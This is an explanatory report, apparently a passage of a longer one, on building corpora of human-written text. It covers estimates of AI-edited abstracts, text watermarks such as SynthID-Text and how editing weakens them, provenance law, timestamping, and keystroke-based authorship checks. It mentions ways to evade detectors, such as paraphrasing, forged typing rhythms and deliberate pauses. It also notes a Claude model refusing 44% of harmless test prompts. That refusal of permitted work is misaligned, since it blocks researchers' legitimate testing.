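Q is less certain because it depends on the model and the prompt. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two teams using this kind of method on the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) do not use Q. They used word frequencies from 2021 and 2022 to predict what share of 2024 abstracts would contain certain words. For a group of rarer words, the actual share was 11.1 percentage points higher than predicted, so they conclude that at least 11% of abstracts had been processed with a language model.

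Holzwarth and colleagues tighten this bound. Let q be the share of documents that contain a marker word, p the share expected from people writing without a model, and r the share among machine-edited documents. Then:

π = (q − p) / (r − p)

This is the prevalence correction again, with a marker word as the detector, r as its sensitivity and p as its false-positive rate. Nobody knows r, but it can't exceed 1, so π must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts were machine-edited.

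Searching for any of a large set of marker words turns the bound into an estimate, because nearly every machine-edited document contains at least one of them, which puts r close to 1. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025.

The expected share p is a linear extrapolation of the 2018 to 2022 trend. If people writing unaided now use "these" in 40% of abstracts instead of 33%, the bound falls from 25% to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may be copying the style of models or deliberately avoiding their favourite words, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger. They expect both to be small compared with direct editing. Surveys offer some support. More than 70% of the researchers who answered a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley used models for help with writing. Respondents may be dishonest, but their answers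 don't depend on any assumption about vocabulary.

An independent estimate of π could in principle be used in the equation to find the detectors' false-positive rate on Karr and colleagues' abstracts, but Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates give a negative rate. Those estimates, for biomedical abstracts, average 31% over 2023 to 2025. If 31% of Karr and colleagues' recent abstracts were machine-edited and Pangram caught 80% of those, it would have flagged at least 25% of the total, but it flagged 14.9%. The fields are different, and many authors probably edited more lightly than Gemini did. Word counts and detectors measure different amounts of AI help, so one can't simply calibrate the other.

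### Expert readers

People can judge texts too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five freelancers who regularly used language models for writing or editing. They read 300 English articles, half of them generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong about one machine-written article and none of the 150 human ones. Four people with little experience of using models for writing did about as well as guessing, and were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

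Individual experts were less reliable than the group. Over the whole test, each wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of human articles, and one missed 41% of the machine text. The group wrongly flagged no human articles, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the New York Times, so their labels depend on trust in those publications.

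Experts and detectors probably make some of the same mistakes. The experts' most common clue was vocabulary such as "vibrant" and "crucial", although they also considered sentence structure, the shape of the whole article and its originality. Someone who has picked up words that a model overuses could mislead both experts and detectors. Using experts to check detectors therefore assumes that experts can tell when a person with an AI-influenced style wrote without AI help, and the test included no writers known to fit that description.

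The team paid each reader $2 per text, so having five readers judge the 50 recent abstracts that Pangram flagged would cost $500. Mixing in abstracts from 2013 to 2015 without telling the readers would show how often they wrongly flag academic prose, which the team did not test them on. Confirming an error rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 human texts. Having five readers check those would cost $300,000, and the readers are not accurate enough to certify that all 30,000 are human.

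## Marking machine text when it is generated

If language models left a recognisable mark in everything they generated, a collector could test new texts for the mark and keep only those without it, instead of judging them by their wording. Google began marking some of its models' text in 2024, and other large providers followed in 2026, when European law began to require it.

A detector such as Pangram may flag text written by a person whose style has become more like machine prose. A mark added when text is generated depends on a secret key that the writer doesn't have, so a change in style can't produce one.

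### Green and red words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) creates one in three steps, which the software repeats for every token:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token to get a starting number for a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and preceding token always give the same lists.
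3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, and the model then picks a token in the usual way.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists for a finished text and count its green tokens, without running the model. Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens in the text and G the number that are green. The test statistic is:

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

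The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. An unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the text has 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or 4.2. This is above a threshold of z = 4, so the text counts as marked. The theoretical false-positive rate at that threshold is about 3 in 100,000.

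A 40-token text with the same 65% share of green tokens has 26 green tokens and a z of only 1.9. Unmarked text would score at least that high about 4% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. At a 65% share, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold.

Predictable passages also carry little signal. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, a δ of 2 raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. But if the red word has a 99.9% chance, the same δ raises the green word's chance from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is right. If a text has so many predictable words that only 55% of its tokens are green, it needs 1,600 tokens to reach the threshold, nine times as many.

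### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text holds a tournament between candidate words instead of raising the scores of a green list. In the simplest version, with one round, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. It then uses the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself to give each candidate a value, g, of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and a tie is settled at random. With more rounds, the winners of each round compete in the next, and each round has its own key.

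The detector recalculates g for every token and takes the average, which is about 1/2 in unmarked text. If the two candidates are different words, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four. If the model draws the same word twice, there is nothing to choose between and the chance stays at one half. For one round, the expected average is therefore:

average g = 1/2 + (chance that the two candidates differ) / 4

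When two words are equally likely, the average is 0.625. When the model gives one word a 99.9% probability, the average is 0.5005, which no detector could tell from chance in a text of ordinary length.

Every word is equally likely to get a 1, so averaged over all possible keys, the model's word probabilities stay the same. Google tested the effect on quality by giving marked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and comparing how often marked and unmarked answers got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the trial covered nearly 20 million responses and found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that marking doesn't annoy users, although Google ran the trial itself and published only overall results. The trial doesn't show how often a detector would find the mark after users had edited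 and published the answers, which a collector needs to know.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Marking affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. Detection was close to chance on computer code, where a model has few free choices.

### What editing does to a mark

Editing does more damage to a watermark than the number of changed words suggests, because the pattern at each token depends on the tokens before it. The reference version of SynthID-Text uses the previous four. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, a token still counts as evidence only if it and all four of its predecessors survive:

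0.75⁵ = 24%

OpenAI's published figures for its own watermark, textGrain, show a similar fall. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words have changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

A watermarked model with a fixed key tends to answer the same question in the same way each time. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the key controls, which makes the answers more varied but weakens the signal. *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a rival scheme, reports that textGrain has the highest detection rate of the watermarks it compares when answers are equally varied.

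Watermarks are harder to detect in edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that the standard version of textGrain becomes undetectable after less editing than Gumbel-max, an older scheme in which the key determines every choice of token. For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the model was typically 90% sure of each one, their formulas imply that roughly 10% of tokens must keep their mark for textGrain to be detectable, compared with 3% for Gumbel-max. These numbers are only a guide, because the theory describes how the limits change as texts get longer and leaves out constant factors.

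### False positives and the need for clean text

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that the mathematics meant to give a watermark's false-positive rate without a sample of human writing often fails to do so.

The usual guarantee on false positives is an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average meets a 1% guarantee, but a provider that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten. In a reconstruction of textGrain, the average false-positive rate stayed near the advertised 1%, but the rates for some keys were well above it.

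A stricter threshold can deal with unlucky keys. To keep the overall risk at 1%, Dao and colleagues would allow a 0.5% chance of drawing a bad key and a 0.5% false-positive rate for the rest, then multiply the two to get the threshold:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

The test would flag a text only if unmarked writing had less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of scoring at least as high. For a green-list watermark, this cutoff is close to the z = 4 threshold in the earlier example.

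This repair doesn't work for the SynthID-Text detector that Google and Anthropic probably use. No formula gives that detector's scores on unmarked text, so its operator has to set the threshold on a sample of unmarked writing that resembles the texts people will later submit. When Dao and colleagues applied thresholds set at 1% to Python code, every key they tried exceeded that limit.

Like other detectors, the most widely used text watermark needs a clean sample, and marked text in that sample would make it less sensitive. But a watermark's operator can more safely use writing from before the key existed, because it can't carry the mark. Changes in subject or format may still make the threshold inaccurate, but imitation of a model's general style shouldn't.

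False positives also matter less to a collector than to a student. The collector loses some human texts, but if an arbitrary key determines which ones, texts by people who write like machines are not especially likely to be lost. The losses would distort the collection only if the test flagged some kinds of writing more than others, as it did with code.

### Which providers mark text

By December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all introduced text watermarks, but their coverage differed:

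- Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that it marks most of the company's AI-generated text.
- Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support it, including several from before August 2026, and applies it worldwide. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.
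- OpenAI lets developers who use its models through the API, its programming interface, choose whether to mark text. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that the company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the European Union.

Meta and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice on marking. Signing commits them to follow it, but doesn't show which of their products already mark text.

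OpenAI's regional limit matters a lot for English. If a student in Chicago wrote an essay with ChatGPT, the text would normally be unmarked, but it would be marked if the student used a current Claude model.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a provider marks text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check Claude models for a watermark without the key or the detector. In the final version of the test, a model had to write out a sentence containing a 40-digit number and finish it with one of four fruits. Only the number's last digit changed between prompts. Because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, a different digit should favour a different fruit.

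In September 2026, before Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as marked, the share of answers naming the fruit Sonnet 5 chose most often varied by 12 percentage points from one digit to another. In November, after the listing changed, that share varied by 47 points on the same prompts, and the pattern closely matched that of another marked Claude model.

This before-and-after comparison is fairly strong evidence of a watermark. However, Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also begun to list as marked, showed no clear change. The planned test on Fable 5.1 was inconclusive because the model refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than others. An unmarked open-weight model also varied by 59 points, so a large variation alone does not prove that a model is watermarked.

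Every provider has its own key, so a collector would have to run each provider's detector separately. Testing for five marks, each with an independent 1% false-positive rate, would discard about 4.9% of human texts. Access is also limited. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations, and the list doesn't mention companies that build detectors. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

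### Searchable records of model output

A provider could instead store everything its models write and let people search the record. This wouldn't change the model's word choices, and it would work on predictable text if the passage was long enough to be distinctive.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues stored 15 million outputs from a language model and compared each new text with them by meaning as well as wording. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the search detected 80% to 97% of outputs that another model had paraphrased. A watermark would do much worse, since paraphrasing replaces most of the words that carry it.

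Accuracy is harder to maintain as the record grows, because each human text has more chances to resemble a stored output by coincidence. If matches were independent, a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of human texts against 15 million outputs would wrongly match nearly all of them against 15 billion. Real matches aren't independent, so the rate would probably rise more slowly, but a large provider would still have to require closer matches and would therefore miss more rewritten machine text.

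Proofreading causes a different error, because the stored output is almost identical to the human draft. If a student asks a model to correct an essay, a search would match the original, even though a person wrote every word. The provider could avoid this by storing the request too, but that would reduce privacy further.

A searchable record of chatbot answers poses a serious privacy risk, because people give chatbots medical questions, legal drafts and private letters. The provider must keep the answers for as long as anyone might want to check them. Storing numerical summaries instead of the text reduces the risk if the record leaks, but searches can still reveal private information. For example, an employer who has an employee's letter could find out whether a chatbot helped write it.

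A record also covers only one company's models. A collector would need to search the records of every major provider, and a model running on someone's own computer would leave no such record. No major provider appears to offer such a search to the public.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

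Under the Act, a mark need only be as reliable as is technically feasible, given its cost, the type of content and the state of the art (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026, *Watermarking*). The Act also exempts systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. Texts that AI has only lightly edited, which are the hardest to recognise by their wording, may therefore reach a collector unmarked.

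The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the accompanying code of practice on 10 June. The code is voluntary and sets out practical steps for meeting the legal duty. About 190 organisations had signed it by August. Signatories also commit to providing a way to detect their marks. Very short passages are exempt from the requirement to mark text.

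Article 50(4) contains a separate duty to tell readers when text published to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of automated market commentary. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, the duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A machine-written newspaper article may therefore lawfully carry no notice.

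Since 1 September 2025, China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required a visible notice on text from services such as chatbots and writing tools, and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Copying the words out of a file leaves the metadata behind, and a user can delete a visible notice, although the measures forbid malicious removal.

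The Chinese rules also require online platforms to label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. A collector could use these labels to exclude posts. But a platform may apply the "suspected" label because a detector flagged the post, so using that label to test the same detector would be circular.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but it doesn't cover text.

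### What a missing mark means

Even perfect compliance with these laws would leave much machine text unmarked. Most of what models wrote between late 2022 and mid-2026 has no mark, and people can still publish it as new. Short answers, factual passages and proofread text may carry too little of the pattern to detect, and a later rewrite can remove it.

Open-weight models are the most lasting gap. Article 50 also applies to them, but software normally adds the mark while the model chooses words, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls that software. Christ, Gunn and colleagues designed a watermark that changes the model's parameters instead, and proved that under certain assumptions nobody can remove it. Even if every developer adopted such a scheme, people could keep using the unmarked models they have already downloaded.

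A negative result therefore shows only that the tests didn't detect the marks they check for. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's watermark can't confirm that a person wrote a text or identify text from another company's model.

A positive result doesn't show who composed a text either. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original. That matters little to a collector who wants text that no model has edited, but one who accepts translations would lose some suitable texts by rejecting marked text.

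### What partial marking achieves

The benefit to a collector depends on two shares. Let c be the share of machine text that carried a mark when a model produced it, and s the share of that text in which the detectors still find the mark. Together they remove a share c × s of the machine text. If false positives are rare enough to ignore, the earlier formula for filtering with a detector gives the share left, with c × s as the sensitivity:

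ε = π(1 − cs) / (1 − πcs)

The table uses Visokay and colleagues' estimate that 32.8% of English-only web pages contain machine text.

| Share of machine text removed (c × s) | Machine text left in the corpus |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 19.6% |
| 80% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 4.7% |
| 98% | 1.0% |

Removing half the machine text from a corpus cuts contamination by less than half, because the corpus shrinks as well. Getting contamination below one text in 10,000, which matters for testing the best detectors, requires finding marks in 99.98% of the machine text.

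No one has published an estimate of c, the share of machine text on the web that is marked. Suppose it is 60%, and detectors find 80% of the marked text, as OpenAI's does in unedited 200-token passages. Filtering would then remove 48% of the machine text and leave a corpus that is 20% machine-written. If people had changed a quarter of the words in every text, s, the share of marked text that detectors find, would fall to 17%, and the corpus would still be about 30% machine-written. If every model marked its text and detectors found 80% of it, the corpus would be 8.9% machine-written, compared with 6% if it were filtered with Pangram 4, without any marks.

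However, a collector can both check for marks and run a detector. In the example with 60% coverage, running Pangram 4 on the texts without detectable marks would reduce the contamination to about 3%, roughly half of what Pangram 4 would leave on its own. This assumes that the two methods miss different texts, which is more plausible here than with two detectors that both judge style, since one of the main reasons for a missing mark is that the provider didn't add one. But short and heavily edited texts are difficult for both methods.

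Detector builders could also train on marked texts or use them to measure sensitivity. The machine examples that builders generate themselves may not resemble what people publish, whereas a marked text shows a model's output after a real person has requested, edited and posted it. Visokay and colleagues could only infer how much machine text Open Pangram misses on the live web, and a large sample of marked pages would allow a more direct check.

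These examples would still be a biased sample, because they would come only from providers that mark text and would favour long passages that people had barely edited. A detector that did well on them might do much worse on other machine text.

Marks could also help to explain why detectors flag so much recent writing. Karr and colleagues couldn't tell whether the abstracts that Pangram flagged were machine-edited or written by people whose style had changed. Suppose someone repeated the study on abstracts from 2027 and found marks in 30% of the flagged ones, using a watermark test with a false-positive rate of 1%. At least 29% of the flags would then be correct:

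(0.30 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 29%

The calculation doesn't depend on people writing as they did before ChatGPT. But it leaves up to 71% of the flags unexplained. To work out how many of those were mistakes, a researcher would need to know how much of the machine text in the sample still carried a detectable mark.

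## Proving that a person wrote a text, or that it existed before a date

A collector who can't find all the machine-written text could instead accept only writing that comes with evidence of a human author. That evidence might be a reliable date, a record of the writing process, a supervisor who watched, or the writer's own statement. Dates are the strongest evidence and cover by far the most text, but they only help with old writing.

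### Hashes and timestamps

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. With the common hash function SHA-256, the hash of a file containing "Hello World!" and a line break begins 03ba204e, and removing the line break changes that to 7f83b165. Nobody can reconstruct an essay from its hash, so a writer can publish the hash and keep the essay private.

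A hash doesn't show when it was calculated, and its owner could lie about the date. Starling Lab (2024) compares this to a trucker who holds the only paperwork for the truck's seal and could cut the seal and write in a new serial number. Someone else therefore has to hold the hash and a record of when they received it, which is what a trusted timestamp provides. An organisation can sign the hash and the time, or the hash can go into a public ledger such as Bitcoin's blockchain, which has copies on computers all over the world.

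Peter Todd built OpenTimestamps, a free service that timestamps files using the Bitcoin ledger. In one example, he tied the hash of a "Hello World!" file to a ledger entry from 28 May 2015. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation and check that it leads to that entry. He thinks the ledger's times are very likely accurate to within two or three hours.

Timestamps cost almost nothing because one ledger entry can cover any number of files. Suppose a collector has four essays, A, B, C and D. A program hashes each essay, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and does the same for C and D. It then hashes those two results together to get the root, and only the root goes into the ledger. To prove that A was in the batch, its owner needs A, B's hash and the combined hash of C and D. With 10,000 essays, each proof needs about 14 hashes.

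A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not when it was written. An essay timestamped in December 2026 may date from 2021, or a model may have written it that morning. *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the method is useful because a stamp can't be back-dated. A library could sign and timestamp a statement that a text dates from 1987, but the stamp would prove only when the library made the claim.

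A timestamp doesn't identify the author either. It is evidence of human authorship only if it is older than the models that could have written the text. In *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping*, Johnson (2021) describes timestamping his own journal for this reason. GPT-3 already existed in 2021, so the timestamp is strong but not conclusive evidence that a human wrote the journal. Johnson also explains that such proofs must be maintained. If the Bitcoin ledger becomes insecure, its old entries will no longer be good evidence unless someone has already timestamped the whole ledger in a successor, and the same applies to each successor in turn.

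### Old copies held by someone else

To prove that a text existed in 2021, a collector needs a record made in 2021 or earlier. In *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here’s how to protect it*, the journalist Benj Edwards (2020) proposed making such records on a very large scale. Every device would send a hash to a public ledger whenever someone saved a file. A "cryptographic ark" would hold digitised twentieth-century books, films, periodicals and websites, all timestamped by about 1 January 2022.

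No one appears to have built the ark as Edwards described it. In a later article, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel, and now we’re hoarding pre-AI content* (2025), he calls the cutoff date arbitrary. The choice was lucky, because Visokay and colleagues found almost no language-model text on web pages up to that date.

In 2017 Todd had already timestamped about 750 million files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, as Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports. According to Digital Journal, the files included books and documents, but despite the article's title, he had not finished the Wayback Machine, the Archive's collection of saved web pages. Any text in those 750 million files is older than GPT-2. But the public page for looking up the timestamps later went offline for more than five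 years, so a collector would first have to find someone who had kept the proofs.

The forum post estimates the cost of covering the whole Archive. It assumes 780 billion items, a 32-byte hash for each, and twice that space to make the proofs quick to produce:

2 × 32 bytes × 780 billion ≈ 50 terabytes

Disks of that size cost a few hundred dollars, and the post suggests a five-figure annual budget. Commenters thought that was far too low. One estimated that the necessary engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year, and another pointed out that a program would have to read more than 100 petabytes of files to calculate the hashes. Even a new advertisement or page design changes a web page's hash, so the proof is useful only to someone who still has the exact old copy.

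Most old texts have no timestamp, so a collector has to trust whoever kept the copy, who may have altered it. In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors discovered that the operator of archive.today, a site that saves web pages, had inserted the name of a blogger the operator was in a dispute with into some saved pages (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*). English Wikipedia linked to the site almost 700,000 times. Two days after the evidence appeared, the editors agreed to remove the links.

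The alterations had nothing to do with language models, but they show why a collector should want the same text from two archives with different owners. A forger would then have to alter both. Several kinds of independent copy exist:

- **Web captures.** Common Crawl's snapshots are dated collections that many research groups have downloaded, so a later change to one copy would not match the others.
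- **Dataset releases.** The site lowbackgroundsteel.ai lists a complete copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. A release like this fixes the wording of millions of articles at once, whatever editors do to them afterwards.
- **Printed books.** Thousands of owners hold copies of a popular book. Many countries also have legal deposit, which obliges publishers to give a national library a copy of each book, and the library's record of its arrival is independent of the date on the title page.
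- **The Arctic Code Vault.** GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stored its February 2020 snapshot in a former coal mine near the North Pole. It would be very hard to tamper with, but it holds software, so the only prose is in comments and documentation.

Together these sources contain far more text than any detector builder needs. *Timestamping through the Singularity* proposes timestamping Sci-Hub and LibGen, which together hold about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books, but these are pirate libraries that a company could not safely use. Most of the cost of old text comes from scanning, checking and licensing it. Old text also can't show how people write in 2026.

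### Records of the writing process

For new text, a collector could ask for evidence of how the writer produced it. Google Docs keeps a document's earlier versions, and an essay written over three evenings looks different there from one pasted in all at once. Some tools record more, such as Grammarly Authorship, which labels each passage as typed, pasted from a web page or pasted from an unknown source. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman (2026), announced in March that tracking would be on by default for higher education in its own editor.

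Such tools can't help with a finished essay. *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* (Thibault and Sorokin, 2024) explains that a program has to collect the keystrokes while the person types. Gaps in the record are also hard to interpret. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that Authorship labels text "Unknown" whether a student typed it before switching the tool on or Google's Gemini generated it inside the document. Anyone collecting a clean sample would have to reject both kinds of text.

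Even if a record shows no pasting, the writer may have retyped a model's answer. Several teams have tested whether a program can tell composing from copying. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) collected 4,992 argumentative essays from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers before ChatGPT's release, then paid other workers to retype 500 of the best ones. People who were composing paused more before words and sentences, deleted more and went back to insert text. People who were copying typed more steadily from beginning to end. A classifier that used these differences was 99% accurate.

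That is probably close to the best case, because the copyists had no reason to hide what they were doing. A student trying to deceive a teacher could pause and make corrections on purpose. An earlier study that Crossley and colleagues describe reached only 78% with short emails and a fable. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) cites accuracies of over 95% in a controlled experiment and over 90% in a large-scale assessment.

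In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used typing patterns to detect answers copied from ChatGPT. In one group, 34 students wrote answers unaided and later retyped answers from the chatbot. In another, 90 participants reworded the chatbot's answers as they typed. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that were copied with the share of copied texts that were flagged. The classifier that did best on retyped answers scored about 91% on them, but 76% on reworded ones. A neural network scored 87% on reworded answers, but still misjudged about 17% of the honest texts and 17% of the reworded ones.

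Everyone wrote unaided in the first session and with ChatGPT in the second, so practice may explain part of the difference. The classifiers also worked poorly on collections they weren't trained on. When Mehta and colleagues trained one on two older collections of typing and tested it on their own collection, it put nearly every text in the same class, misclassifying 95% of one kind of text and 1% of the other.

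Another approach is to examine where a typist pauses. People who are composing tend to slow down before difficult or unexpected words, because they are still working out what to write. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.35 to 0.55 between a word's difficulty and the pause before it during composition, and under 0.15 during copying. The two figures come from different collections of typing, so differences between the people and the tasks may account for some of the gap. A classifier based on typing patterns had an AUROC of 0.83 when tested on 4,971 student essays against four kinds of imitation, from plain pasting to expert forgery. This means it would rank an imitation as more genuine than a real record about one time in six.

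Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company with an interest in the method, but openly acknowledges that simpler checks are weak. In earlier work, Condrey forged typing rhythms that got past five classifiers at least 99.8% of the time.

### What typing leaves open

Even a perfect classifier of keystroke logs would establish only that a person was composing at the keyboard. A student could read a model's essay on a phone, then write out the argument from memory, hesitating as writers do in real composition. The sentences would be partly the student's and partly the model's, and the keystroke log would not show how much came from each.

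For a human baseline, the wording matters more than who came up with the ideas, so an AI-generated text that a person has thoroughly reworded may be acceptable. But people who reword a text often keep whole phrases, and detectors react to those phrases.

The accuracy figures can also be used to estimate how well keystrokes alone could clean a new collection. Suppose 10,000 volunteers each submit an essay and 5% of them reword a model's answer. At the neural network's error rates, a collector would miss about 88 of the 500 reworded essays and reject about 1,660 of the 9,500 honest ones, leaving a collection that is about 1.1% contaminated. If both error rates were 1%, as Crossley and colleagues' accuracy suggests for plain copying, five machine-derived essays would remain among about 9,400, or roughly one in 1,900. A collection that clean would be good enough to train a classifier, but not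 to confirm the error rates that vendors now advertise.

### Supervised and commissioned writing

In an exam hall, candidates write by hand or on computers without an internet connection, while a supervisor checks that nobody uses a phone or consults anything else. Cheating still happens, but a candidate can't easily get a model to write the essay beforehand, because nobody outside the exam board has seen the question.

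National exams could supply hundreds of thousands of recent scripts a year. The scripts are already written, so most of the expense would be in getting permission, removing names and typing up the handwriting. Software could do the typing, but someone would have to check each file against the original, as with scanned books. Exam prose also differs from most of the work detectors judge, which people have had days to polish. Candidates have an hour or so, can't look anything up and rarely revise.

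Researchers who commission writing can choose the task, but recent collections are small. AITDNA, from 2026, has 95 unaided texts. Mehta and colleagues' rewording experiment produced about 180. In its first session, 90 people each answered two questions unaided, writing at least 750 words across both answers. Participants could not copy and paste, but the team relied on instructions to keep them from using AI in that session.

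Published costs are scarce. Crossley and colleagues paid $12 for a session of 40 to 50 minutes, or about $60,000 for their 4,992 essays. The sessions were unsupervised, but supervision was hardly necessary in 2022. Repeating the exercise on the same platform today would produce a very different result, since Xu and Malkin flagged 84% of their Mechanical Turk participants in 2025 for probable model use. Collecting new essays of the same quality would require a room, equipment and a supervisor, which might cost several times as much.

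### Signatures, marks and rules

The easiest way to establish human authorship is to ask the author. Several schemes attach the answer to the text or penalise people who lie, but none involves watching the text being written.

C2PA, an industry standard, defines a signed record of a file's origin and history. The record contains a hash of the content, statements about how it was made, and a digital signature. Anyone can check that the content hasn't changed since it was signed and see which certificate was used. This works best with cameras, because a camera can sign a photograph when it is taken. But a word processor receives the same characters whether the user composes the text or copies it from another screen.

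Plain text is also hard for the standard to handle because a text file has no separate place to store the record. Recent versions of the specification allow software to encode it in invisible Unicode characters within the text. Many programs strip out such characters, so a collector can infer nothing from a missing record. Changing a single word also breaks the match with the hash. A valid record shows what the signer claimed. In 2020, Edwards also objected to an early proposal of this kind because records naming the creator could endanger people who write under authoritarian governments.

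To use the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark, an author signs an agreement that the book meets the Guild's rules, and the Guild lists the book in a public register. The Guild owns the mark and can act against someone who misuses it, but it relies on the author's word and doesn't supervise or test the writing. An author with a reputation to protect has a good reason to be honest. A collector could use the mark to find whole books at almost no cost apart from licensing, though the rules allow some AI help.

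Proof-of-personhood schemes can show that an account belongs to a unique person, but not that the person wrote a particular text. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises and gives each person a single digital credential, which they can use to show a website that they are human without giving their name. This makes it hard for one operator to run a thousand accounts. It could help a collector ensure that 5,000 essays were submitted by 5,000 different people, but any of them could still paste in a model's answer.

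Online communities can also forbid machine-generated text. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own writing or to translate articles from Wikipedia's other language editions. An article that follows the rule may therefore still contain a good deal of machine-generated wording.

Enforcement relies mostly on volunteers who notice suspicious text. Since August 2025 editors have been able to nominate suspect articles for rapid deletion, and since December 2025 an automatic filter has checked new edits for signs of AI text. In September 2026 Wikipedia began to warn people who paste text that still carries hidden data from a chatbot. These checks catch careless users but miss anyone who removes the traces. Editors also judge partly by wording, so the surviving articles are a sample biased against wording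 that editors associate with AI. The rule probably reduces the amount of AI text in new Wikipedia articles, but it can't prove that a person wrote any particular one.

### Privacy, exclusion and selection

Keystroke records pose a privacy risk because they preserve every sentence the writer deleted, and typing rhythm can identify a person. Condrey proposes storing only the timing, rounded to 5 milliseconds, which should blur the fine rhythm that identifies people but keep the long pauses that indicate thought. This is plausible, but the estimates of how much privacy it protects are projections from other people's data, and Condrey has not tested them on rounded records.

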